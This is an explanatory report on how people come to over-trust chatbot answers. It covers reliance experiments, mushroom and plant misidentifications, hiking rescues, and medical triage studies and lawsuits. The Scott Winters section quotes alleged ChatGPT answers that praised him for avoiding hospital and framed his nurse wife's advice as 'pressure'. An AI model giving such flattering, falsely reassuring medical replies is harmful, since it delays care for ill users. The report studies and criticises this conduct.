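| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support a weaker claim. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4, and full traces did not raise acceptance of wrong answers at all. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so 4 points is about four answers. Earlier experiments that the paper reviews did find that explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

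Participants rated the one-sided case helpful 83 percent of the time, more often than any other explanation. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, and 44 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent. Participants were therefore much more willing to accept an answer when they felt they had understood it, but their judgments were no more accurate. They were right 56 percent of the time with traces they found helpful and 67 percent with the others.

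### Warmth

Friendliness is weaker evidence of knowledge than fluency is, but it is some evidence of motive. A person who is kind to us is less likely to want to mislead us, and a doctor who listens may learn more about the problem. A chatbot's warmth can come from a single line of instructions, so it may not be evidence of good intentions or careful listening.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used such a line to make a warm version of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Everyone saw three right and three wrong answers from the chatbot and could search the web. Half the participants saw opening answers with the same content in a friendlier style, with emojis and the greeting "Amazing question!"

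People were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement (an effect of 0.72 on the log-odds scale). Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67 percent chance of accepting it from the warm one.

The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.030), and the warm chatbot raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much (0.66), though that increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth seems to have made people more agreeable in general. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right, which is possible because those who rejected its answer could still pick another wrong option. The chatbots also differed only modestly in perceived warmth, with participants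 rating the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66.

### A record of correct answers

Most people would give past performance more weight than style. This is reasonable when judging other people, because related human abilities tend to occur together. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar, whom we would also expect to be good at constructing sentences. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, whose research the article describes, argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

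A model's accuracy on a topic depends on how well its training text covers that topic, so 50 correct answers about common painkillers are poor evidence that it will be right about a regional mushroom. Users can't easily tell which topics are well covered.

The record may also be wrong, because people count only the errors they notice. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. About two thirds of the users had noticed a hallucination, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent weren't sure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49 percent reported no change and 31 percent a significant loss. Unchanged trust isn't necessarily a sign of overconfidence, since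 someone who was already cautious may have had no reason to change.

### How often people check

These cues would matter less if people looked answers up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Participants who saw no chatbot answer drew on their own internet searches for 93 percent of their responses, compared with 19 percent for those who saw one. Many said they had relied on the linked sources, but far fewer had clicked on a link. One participant explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it.

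Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend largely on personal habit. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, browser software recorded which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how much people checked, but those who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict better results. That may be specific to these questions, because the researchers took the wrong options from common misleading search results.

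Asking the chatbot again is a poor way to check its answer. Liu and colleagues planted false statements in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, who used it to rank survival items, summarize an article and plan a trip. People whose final work contained few of the false statements tended to read the task closely before starting and to edit the text they pasted. Those whose work contained many copied whole passages and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but then used the statement anyway. These are correlations, and the time limits made it hard to finish without the chatbot, so the study cannot show that copying caused the errors.

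### Appropriate reliance

A person relies on a chatbot appropriately by accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues set their chatbot to be wrong on half of the questions, so their results fill in all four cells. These are the figures for people who saw answers with no expression of doubt:

| Chatbot's answer | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
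| Right | Appropriate reliance: 88.5% | Underreliance: 11.5% |
| Wrong | Overreliance: 67.0% | Appropriate rejection: 33.0% |

People who never saw the chatbot's answers got 77.9 percent right on the questions that the chatbot answered correctly and 64.7 percent on the others. The chatbot therefore added 10.6 points when it was right and took away 31.7 when it was wrong. Whether it helped overall depends on how often it was right. If *a* is that share, the benefit and the damage cancel out when

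$$10.6\,a = 31.7\,(1-a)$$

which gives *a* ≈ 0.75. Below about 75 percent accuracy, these people would have done better without the chatbot.

Suppose instead that the chatbot were right 95 percent of the time and people behaved in the same way. Over 1,000 questions, it would prevent about 101 errors among the 950 it answered correctly and cause about 16 among the 50 it answered incorrectly. It would prevent far more errors than it caused, but a person harmed by one of the 16 could still truthfully say that it had misled them. Overreliance can therefore injure some people even when a chatbot helps many more.

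Less trust is not always better, because someone who rejects every answer avoids overreliance but also rejects the correct ones. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which made them less accurate when the answer was correct.

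Expressing doubt in words has a similar drawback: it helps readers when the answer is wrong but hurts them when it is right. Kim and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" to half of the answers that one group saw. When the answer was wrong, the phrase raised the share of people who reached the correct conclusion from 43.6 to 52.0 percent. When the answer was right, it lowered that share from 92.2 to 89.2 percent. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", produced both a larger gain on wrong answers (15.2 points) and a larger loss on right ones (11.7 points). These comparisons were exploratory, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Such phrases help most on answers that are likely to be wrong, and adding them to every answer would lose some of the benefit.

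The table also counts all errors equally, but in medicine some errors are more harmful than others. Accepting a false warning may lead to an unnecessary trip to hospital, while accepting false reassurance or rejecting a correct warning may lead to a death. A sensible person would want more evidence before accepting "this is safe" than before accepting "get help now", even if the chatbot were equally accurate about both.

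### Paid quizzes and frightened users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were paid to answer questions they hadn't chosen. A mistake cost them 25 cents in one experiment and 10 pence in another. Three of the experiments made the chatbot wrong half the time, which is useful for measuring overreliance but is probably a much higher error rate than most people encounter. Several of the models are old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many subjects, but that may give users less practice noticing the ones that remain.

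Higher stakes could make people more careful. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11 percent of respondents said they adjusted their trust to the situation, and one wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". For things that had to be correct, the same person's trust fell to 70 or 80 percent. But these people were describing themselves while calm. Someone with chest pain at night may check more because the answer matters, or may accept the first answer that relieves the fear. A person who is feverish or confused may be unable to compare two sources at all. None of these experiments distinguishes between those possibilities. Shekar and colleagues came closest, but their participants only imagined being the patient, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may act differently when the symptoms are their own.

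Experiments are even further from testing the effects of isolation. Kim's participants spent a median of about 20 minutes on the task, and Yazan's averaged the same. According to testimony, the man in Readfield, Maine, used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. A small effect of warmth over six trivia questions might grow over months of conversation, or it might fade as the user got used to the style. Warmth might also matter more to someone with no friend or relative to ask for a second opinion.

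Researchers would have to settle this by studying real conversations and some record of what the users did next, because it would be unethical to give dangerous advice to people who are ill or alone.

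## Substances, plants and routes wrongly judged safe

Acting on a single answer can injure someone. In several known cases, the answer seems to have been correct only under a condition it left out, for example that a salt substitute was for cleaning or that a climb would take eight hours. Readers can easily miss the omission because the sentence still looks complete.

### Bromide in place of table salt

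The 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning went to the emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he mentioned no medicines or supplements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that his blood test showed far too much chloride, although he had spent three months removing chloride from his diet. The laboratory's instrument registers large amounts of bromide as chloride. The test result and advice from poison control specialists led the doctors to suspect bromide, and a dedicated test confirmed it at 1,700 milligrams per liter.

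During his first day on the ward, he became more paranoid, saw and heard things that weren't there, and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily. They gave him intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug. His symptoms eased over three weeks, and he was still well without the drug two weeks after he left.

As he recovered, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health and was surprised that all the advice he could find was about cutting sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt.

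He was responsible for much of this. He came up with the theory and tested it on himself, and the case report doesn't mention him consulting a doctor or pharmacist. He was also distilling his own water and eating such a restricted diet that he was deficient in vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate.

ChatGPT's role is harder to judge, because his doctors never saw the conversation. When they tested ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They thought a medical expert would be highly unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute.

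Doctors once recommended replacing table salt with sodium bromide as a way of giving the drug. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, reports a New York doctor's view that the compound tastes very like common salt and can replace it on bread, butter and eggs. His patients had epilepsy and took 20 grains three times a day, or about 4 grams daily. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) adds that patients who cut down on table salt needed only half as much bromide. The man therefore probably increased the bromide's effect by giving up ordinary salt. The usual treatment for bromide poisoning is a drip of salt water.

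Bromide was common in over-the-counter remedies in the early 20th century, when it may have contributed to up to 8 percent of psychiatric admissions. American regulators removed it from medicines between 1975 and 1989. Someone planning a diet would need to know that bromide is a drug and builds up in the body.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which tell users not to rely on its output as a sole source. That advice is sensible, but few people read the terms before asking for dietary advice.

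### Poison hemlock taken for carrot tops

In January 2026 a YouTuber called Kristi told her Instagram followers that ChatGPT had nearly killed her best friend. *Woman 'nearly died' after ChatGPT gave her incorrect advice over poisonous plant* (Rosemurgey, 2026) reports Kristi's secondhand account, which is supported by screenshots. The friend had photographed a plant and asked ChatGPT what it was. ChatGPT identified it as carrot foliage, citing its "finely divided and feathery leaves", and listed several lookalikes, including poison hemlock. When the friend asked directly whether it was hemlock, ChatGPT repeatedly answered no. After another photo, it said the plant lacked hemlock's smooth, hollow stems with purple blotches, although the picture appeared to show such stems.

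The friend then asked Kristi, who put the photo into the image search tool Google Lens, which identified the plant as poison hemlock. Given the same photos in a new conversation, ChatGPT also identified the plant as poisonous. The answers may have differed because the first conversation already contained the word "carrot" and later answers continued from it. Random variation could also explain the difference.

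IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* opens by reporting that the woman ate the plant, but the rest of the article describes a near miss, so it seems nobody ate it. The article mentions no botanist, so the identification as hemlock depends on two other programs and on what readers can see in the screenshots.

A gardener in Ohio faced a similar disagreement in April 2026. A plant app identified a weed in the garlic bed as poison hemlock, but two AI chatbots insisted that it wasn't. The gardener sent photos to an American gardening advice service, whose reply appears in Ask Extension's *Weed Identification* (2026). After consulting a colleague, the expert said the photos were not definitive but showed a hairless stem and what looked like the first purple blotches. Unlike the chatbots, the expert acknowledged the uncertainty, and advised the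 gardener to assume the plant was hemlock and wear gloves, because being wrong would waste only a little time.

### From a photograph to a name

An identification app runs a photograph through a neural network, a program whose internal numbers training has adjusted to pick out edges, textures and shapes. The network scores the photograph against every species in its library and ranks them by probability, but many apps show only one name, as South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* explains. In a chatbot, one component turns the picture into numbers, and the language model treats those numbers as part of the text it is continuing. The model then generates the name, the reasons for it and any warning as ordinary text.

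Telling similar species apart is a distinct skill. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that specialized image programs have reached near-human or better results on such tasks, but developers of models combining images and language have largely neglected to test for this skill.

Lookalikes cause trouble even for a perfect program, because the feature that separates them may not be in the picture. Poison hemlock belongs to the same family as carrots, parsnips, fennel and dill, and a hollow stem shows only when someone cuts it. Mushroom experts may need the smell, the base of the stem, the material it grew on and the color of the spores. For two candidate species, the odds after seeing a photo are

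$$\frac{P(\text{edible}\mid\text{photo})}{P(\text{deadly}\mid\text{photo})}=\frac{P(\text{photo}\mid\text{edible})}{P(\text{photo}\mid\text{deadly})}\times\frac{P(\text{edible})}{P(\text{deadly})}$$

If the two species look identical from that angle, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the photo adds no information and the answer depends only on how common each species is. Suppose the edible one is nine times as common (an invented figure). The best possible answer is then "edible, 90 percent". That answer is perfectly calibrated, yet one in ten of the people who ate because of it would be poisoned.

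### How often the tools are right

Plant identification apps are fairly accurate for hobby use. Scimex's *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner* describes a test of six apps on 38 species, in which even the best were wrong about one time in eight. Results varied most when the photo showed leaves without flowers. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* tested apps on wild plants in Alberta. Flora Incognita identified the right species 79.2 percent of the time and iNaturalist 66.5 percent.

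Mushroom apps have done worse. An Australian study, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, tested three apps on photos of 78 specimens that people had sent to a poisons center and a botanic garden in 2020 and 2021. The apps recognized between 30 and 44 percent of the poisonous ones. The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times reports that in a later test of 12 tools, the best failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy dropped sharply for young mushrooms and for ones already cleaned for cooking, which is when someone planning to eat them is likely to check.

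The software company Quesma tested recent general-purpose models on 1,040 photos of 55 European species, with labels that experts had checked. It required five Latin names and nothing else, so the models had no room for a warning. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got the species right on its first guess 65 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 54 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 51 percent. Most mistakes were harmless, such as confusing one edible bolete with another. But the best models in an earlier round, Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, still took about 12 percent of poisonous mushrooms for edible ones. Some deadly species fared much worse across the models tested:

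| Deadly species | Named correctly | Taken for an edible species | A typical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | Fairy ring champignon |

People don't usually ask for Latin names in a list, so Quesma also asked nine models "What mushroom is that?" about 360 photos of poisonous species. The results were much more encouraging, with only one of the 3,240 answers naming an edible species without any warning. Gemini 3.8 Flash mistook a deadly brown roll-rim for a shiitake and added that cooks in Asia prize it.

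Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right species in 64 percent of these answers, and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. But when GPT-6 Astra was wrong, it always asked for more evidence, such as a photo of the underside, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 81 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be safer for people picking mushrooms, even though it was less accurate.

Chatbots can also give dangerous advice alongside a warning. When shown a death cap from above, several models misidentified it as a brittlegill, a group with many edible species. Two of them told the user not to eat it, but also suggested tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out. Mushroom hunters do use that test, but on mushrooms they already know are brittlegills.

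Few users could catch a chatbot's mistake about whether a mushroom is safe to eat. *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a survey of German laypeople, found that participants recognized an average of two out of 12 local fungi and correctly judged the edibility of 36 percent.

### Mushrooms eaten after an AI check

In the summer of 2026, a family of three in Wuhan, China, ate wild mushrooms resembling an edible local kind after checking them with an AI tool. All three fell ill. The nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure from amatoxins, the poisons in death caps, and went home after eight days of treatment. 长江日报's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇* (2026), from a Wuhan newspaper, reports that the tool had identified the mushrooms as non-toxic. According to 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), a later health news report, the tool had merely not indicated that they were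 poisonous. Those are very different answers, and neither report names the tool or quotes it. (The later report's headline also turns the boy into a four-year-old girl.)

The parents claimed years of foraging experience and used the AI as an extra precaution. The check may have removed a doubt that would otherwise have stopped them. The poisoning was then falsely reassuring too, because the vomiting caused by amatoxins often stops for a day or two while the poison attacks the liver. The boy's doctor said the parents had at first hoped to avoid a hospital stay. Within a night of his admission, a blood marker of liver damage rose from 1.5 to 10 times the normal level.

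That same summer, a man in Zhuji, in eastern China, picked mushrooms near his home, then cooked and ate them after an AI tool supposedly certified them as non-toxic, according to *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026) in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报. He spent time in intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown, but recovered. The hospital's findings are good evidence of the poisoning, but his exchange with the tool is unpublished.

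The same article recounts an earlier dispute over Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. A user fell ill after eating mushrooms from a housing estate that Doubao had identified as shaggy manes, which are edible. An executive replied in June 2026 that the answer had warned of a highly poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild. The company was defending its product and chose which lines to quote, but if its account is accurate, the user ate the mushrooms despite the warning. Even so, a reader may remember mostly the edible name when an answer gives it first and the warning afterwards.

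Yang (2026) reports in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* that French poison specialists warned of a jump in mushroom poisonings in November 2026. They suspected that the use of AI to identify species was contributing to the rise, but a good mushroom season or a fashion for foraging would also produce more poisonings.

### Routes planned with a chatbot

Three novice hikers from Roseville, California, needed rescuing from Mount Shasta at the end of August 2026. They told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and what to pack. According to the official timeline in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), they left camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after climbers should turn back. They came down in the dark, one of them hurt his knee, and they strayed into a canyon,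 where they spent the night.

The sheriff's office called the use of AI a "critical misstep" and said Gemini had recommended far less food and water than the hikers needed, especially once a planned eight-hour ascent became a multiday ordeal. The supplies might have been closer to adequate for eight hours. A ranger would have added a margin for getting lost, and the hikers could have phoned the ranger station to ask. Nick Meyers, who runs the Forest Service's climbing program on the mountain, was less critical of the chatbot. "It wasn't terrible information," he told Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), adding that the hikers had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions. One of those decisions, regardless of Gemini's answer, was to keep walking for seven hours after the turnaround time.

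Meyers's team has met other visitors with bad AI advice. One woman camped near a "No Camping" sign because ChatGPT had told her she could. A man at a trailhead carried an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain (Peterson, 2026, *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*).

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was blamed for stranding a hiker near Vancouver in October 2026 before the facts were clear. A helicopter crew lifted the 16-year-old from the Widowmaker Arete, a steep ridge on Crown Mountain that normally requires ropes. *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (Haro, 2026) reported that Claude had sent him off course. Two days later, *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Haro, 2026) reported that the hiker denied this, saying he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails.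 IT之家's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖* (2026), summarizing a New York Times article, explains that he mistook the ridge for the gully he had meant to climb. Nobody has published a wrong answer from Claude in this case, and he may have misread the terrain.

Other incidents involved routes that were out of season or did not exist. In May 2025, hikers near Vancouver who had consulted ChatGPT called for rescue after walking into snow in sneakers. Two tourists set out for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in the Andes, which does not exist. *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip* (Tangermann, 2026) describes both incidents. Calling a local guide or checking a current snow report would probably have exposed either mistake. An invented canyon is a hallucination in the strict sense, and it is easier to catch than a missing warning about snow on a real trail because people can check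 a map.

There is no sign so far that chatbots have made rescues more common. Peterson reports that the share of Grand Teton National Park visitors who used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26 percent in about a year. Yet Mount Shasta was on track for its usual dozen or so rescues in 2026. Wyoming had 312 search and rescue calls by late October, a pace that would bring it to about 385 for the year, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. These totals are too small and too variable to rule out a modest effect, and chatbots may also have helped some people prepare who would once have set out with no plan.

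### A recipe for toxic gas

The Guardian reported in August 2023 that a recipe bot run by Pak'nSave, a New Zealand supermarket chain, had suggested a drink that would give off poisonous gas. The bot used a language model to invent meals from leftovers that customers typed in, and customers had begun entering household products. It responded to water, bleach and ammonia with a recipe for an "aromatic water mix", which it described as refreshing. Mixing bleach and ammonia produces chloramine, though news stories generally called the gas chlorine.

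No injury was reported. The customers were trying to provoke absurd recipes, and the company complained that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately, so the incident is weak evidence that an ordinary shopper was in danger. It shows that the program could turn a list of ingredients into a cheerful recipe without any effective check that they were food or safe together. Almost anyone would balk at drinking bleach, but far fewer people would notice the danger if the same mixture appeared as a recipe for a bathroom cleaner, since both ingredients are ordinary cleaning products and only the combination is dangerous.

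## Symptoms explained away

People may ask a chatbot about the same symptom for weeks, and each reassuring answer can make it easier to keep waiting. The usual harm is delayed treatment, and its effect is hard to assess because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done if treated earlier.

### Scott Winters and the clots in his lungs

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, quotes answers from GPT-4o, the model he was using, but no court has tested his account.

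Winters became ill in 2022 and consulted several doctors, who he alleges largely dismissed his symptoms. He was finally diagnosed in 2024 with bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine and a chronic prostate condition. He started using ChatGPT that June, at first mostly for everyday questions and Bible study. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, the answer listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025, ChatGPT was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements. He alleges that the advice to consult a professional faded as he used ChatGPT more.

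The dizzy spells began in June 2025.

| When | What happened to Winters | ChatGPT's alleged answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Sudden dizziness at home | His vital signs were normal; it mentioned a neurologist in passing |
| June 8 | Dizziness so severe that he stopped a sermon; emergency staff judged him stable | He should "take it easy" and would improve |
| June 10 | Could not walk and crawled to the bathroom | Instructions for getting back to his recliner, then rest, fluids and breathing |
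| Later in June | People at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital | Staying at home was "incredibly brave" |
| About two weeks before the emergency | More dizzy spells | His condition would become serious only after 8 to 10 more episodes |
| Hours before the emergency | Tenderness in his groin | "Not something dangerous" |

ChatGPT also told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It wrote that some drugs might help "with a skilled provider", but that he could probably recover without them. Many answers used the language of his faith. If the quoted answers are representative, ChatGPT was clearly being sycophantic, because it praised him for the choice he was already making.

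On July 13, Winters called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. Scans showed massive clots in both lungs, a condition called pulmonary embolism. According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he moved so little. They also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms, and one wrote that he did not appear to have dysautonomia.

ChatGPT's role in the harm depends on which of these two medical explanations is correct. If small clots were already causing the dizziness on June 4, they formed before his weeks in the recliner, and the main harm was missing a scan that might have found them. If the clots formed later, the advice to stay in the recliner matters more. A hospital visit in June might have helped in either case. But the emergency staff who examined him on June 8 did not find an emergency, and the dizziness would have kept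 him in the chair for some of that time regardless of ChatGPT's answers.

Winters had other sources of advice. Members of his church wanted him to go to the hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. The complaint alleges that on July 14, the day after the embolism, ChatGPT helped him plan to recover at home instead of in the rehabilitation program his doctors recommended. When he wrote that his wife would make him go, ChatGPT described her view as "pressure".

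The dated quotations and hospital notes are the most useful parts of the complaint, because OpenAI and the hospital hold the originals. Its general claims need more caution because some seem to come from other lawsuits. One refers to a "fatal injury" in California, although Winters survived and lives in Florida.

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Winters accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license. OpenAI's statement does not establish whether the quoted answers are accurate or whether they were reasonable.

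### Warren Tierney's cancer

Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old trained psychologist from Killarney, Ireland, asked ChatGPT in 2025 about a sore throat and trouble swallowing. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet retelling a Daily Mail interview, quotes one answer as "Cancer? Highly unlikely—no red-flag symptoms, stable, improving." Difficulty swallowing is a standard warning sign of esophageal cancer. According to Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Told a Man His Symptoms Were Fine*, when Tierney reported that he had managed to swallow a cookie, ChatGPT called it a "very encouraging sign". It also joked that if he had cancer, it would write his court affidavit and buy him a Guinness. He eventually went to a hospital, where doctors found stage-four esophageal cancer.

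Tierney thinks he lost at least two months by relying on ChatGPT, but it was not the only cause of delay. His partner, Evelyn Dore, wrote in *Help our kids grow up with a Dad*, the family's fundraising appeal, that doctors had first sent him home with reflux tablets and that the couple had to beg the emergency department to take him seriously. The published accounts don't date these visits, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to ChatGPT and how much to the doctors.

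None of these accounts includes evidence that earlier care would have changed the outcome. Stage-four cancer has already spread, and his may have been incurable two months earlier too. The five-year survival rate for his disease is usually given as 5 to 10 percent. Earlier treatment might still have given him more time or relieved his symptoms.

Tierney himself said ChatGPT's answer was statistically likely to be right. Esophageal cancer is rare at 37, so "highly unlikely" may have been well calibrated. The answer was still poor advice, because even a small chance of cancer is enough reason to examine someone who can't swallow properly. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended for treating any health condition and is no substitute for professional advice.

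### A test of ChatGPT Health

Individual cases can't show how often a chatbot misses an emergency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool. They tested it on 60 written cases from 21 medical specialties between January 9 and 11, 2026, days after its launch.

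The cases came from 30 scenarios. Each had one version with measurements, such as blood tests and pulse, and another with only symptoms and history. The researchers ran every version under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach. This gave 30 × 2 × 16 = 960 answers. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, which the researchers compared with the level agreed by three doctors. Half the cases had two acceptable levels. The results for the other half, with a single correct level, were:

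| Correct advice | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies comes from two scenarios. It under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in 5 of 32. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers to these four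 scenarios. Across all six, it under-triaged 33 of 192, or 17 percent. Neither percentage is a real-world rate, because the researchers chose the mix of emergencies.

ChatGPT Health also over-triaged minor cases more often when it had no measurements. It recommended too much care in 95 percent of answers about cases that could stay at home, compared with 34 percent when it had measurements. The scenarios included a sore throat, but also rectal bleeding and blood in the urine after exercise. Advising someone who reports bleeding and has no test results to see a doctor is not reckless, but because so many people use ChatGPT, it could lead to many unnecessary appointments.

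In some of the missed emergencies, the explanation described a danger that the recommendation did not reflect. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote an answer that called the asthma attack "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, yet recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Another answer described the diabetic patient's results as probable early or mild ketoacidosis and gave the same advice. Several answers described the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. But in the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was raised and they could exhale at only 62 percent of their best rate. The researchers considered this a sign of approaching respiratory failure.

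In cases where the doctors accepted two levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 13.3 percent of answers when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 percent without such a comment. The shifts were mostly toward less urgent care, but only 3 of the 480 answers in these cases fell below the acceptable range, so most shifts were between levels that the doctors accepted. In cases with one correct level, the comments had no significant effect on under-triage.

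An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today, a British magazine for family doctors, that the company welcomed independent research but the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company also said it keeps updating the model. OpenAI had earlier stated that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

### The argument over how to test triage

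The journal's reviewers had raised an objection similar to OpenAI's. One thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write, and pointed out that forcing the chatbot to choose among four letters might give different results from letting it answer normally. The same reviewer doubted that the 960 answers counted as 960 separate tests, since most of the variations barely affected the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real patients give less complete information, so the true error rate was probably higher.

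In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that argument on other models. They first wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 4 correct answers out of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

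They then gave six models the original study's cases, changing the wording and the answer format separately. The figures below cover the same two emergencies that the 52 percent figure was based on.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
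| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 21% |

Free text produced the worst scores this time, largely because of how the graders had to mark it. Every answer to the patient-style messages that was marked as under-triage had recommended care the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a test came back high or the patient couldn't do one. The four-level scale has no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the graders chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60 percent of the free-text answers to these messages made the advice depend on information the model did not have, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. The test stopped after one answer, so it could not show what would happen once the patient replied.

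These results weaken the 52 percent figure considerably, but they don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They also generated a new answer for each format, so the models may really have given less urgent advice in some formats. An earlier version of the paper had argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but the larger experiment did not support that claim.

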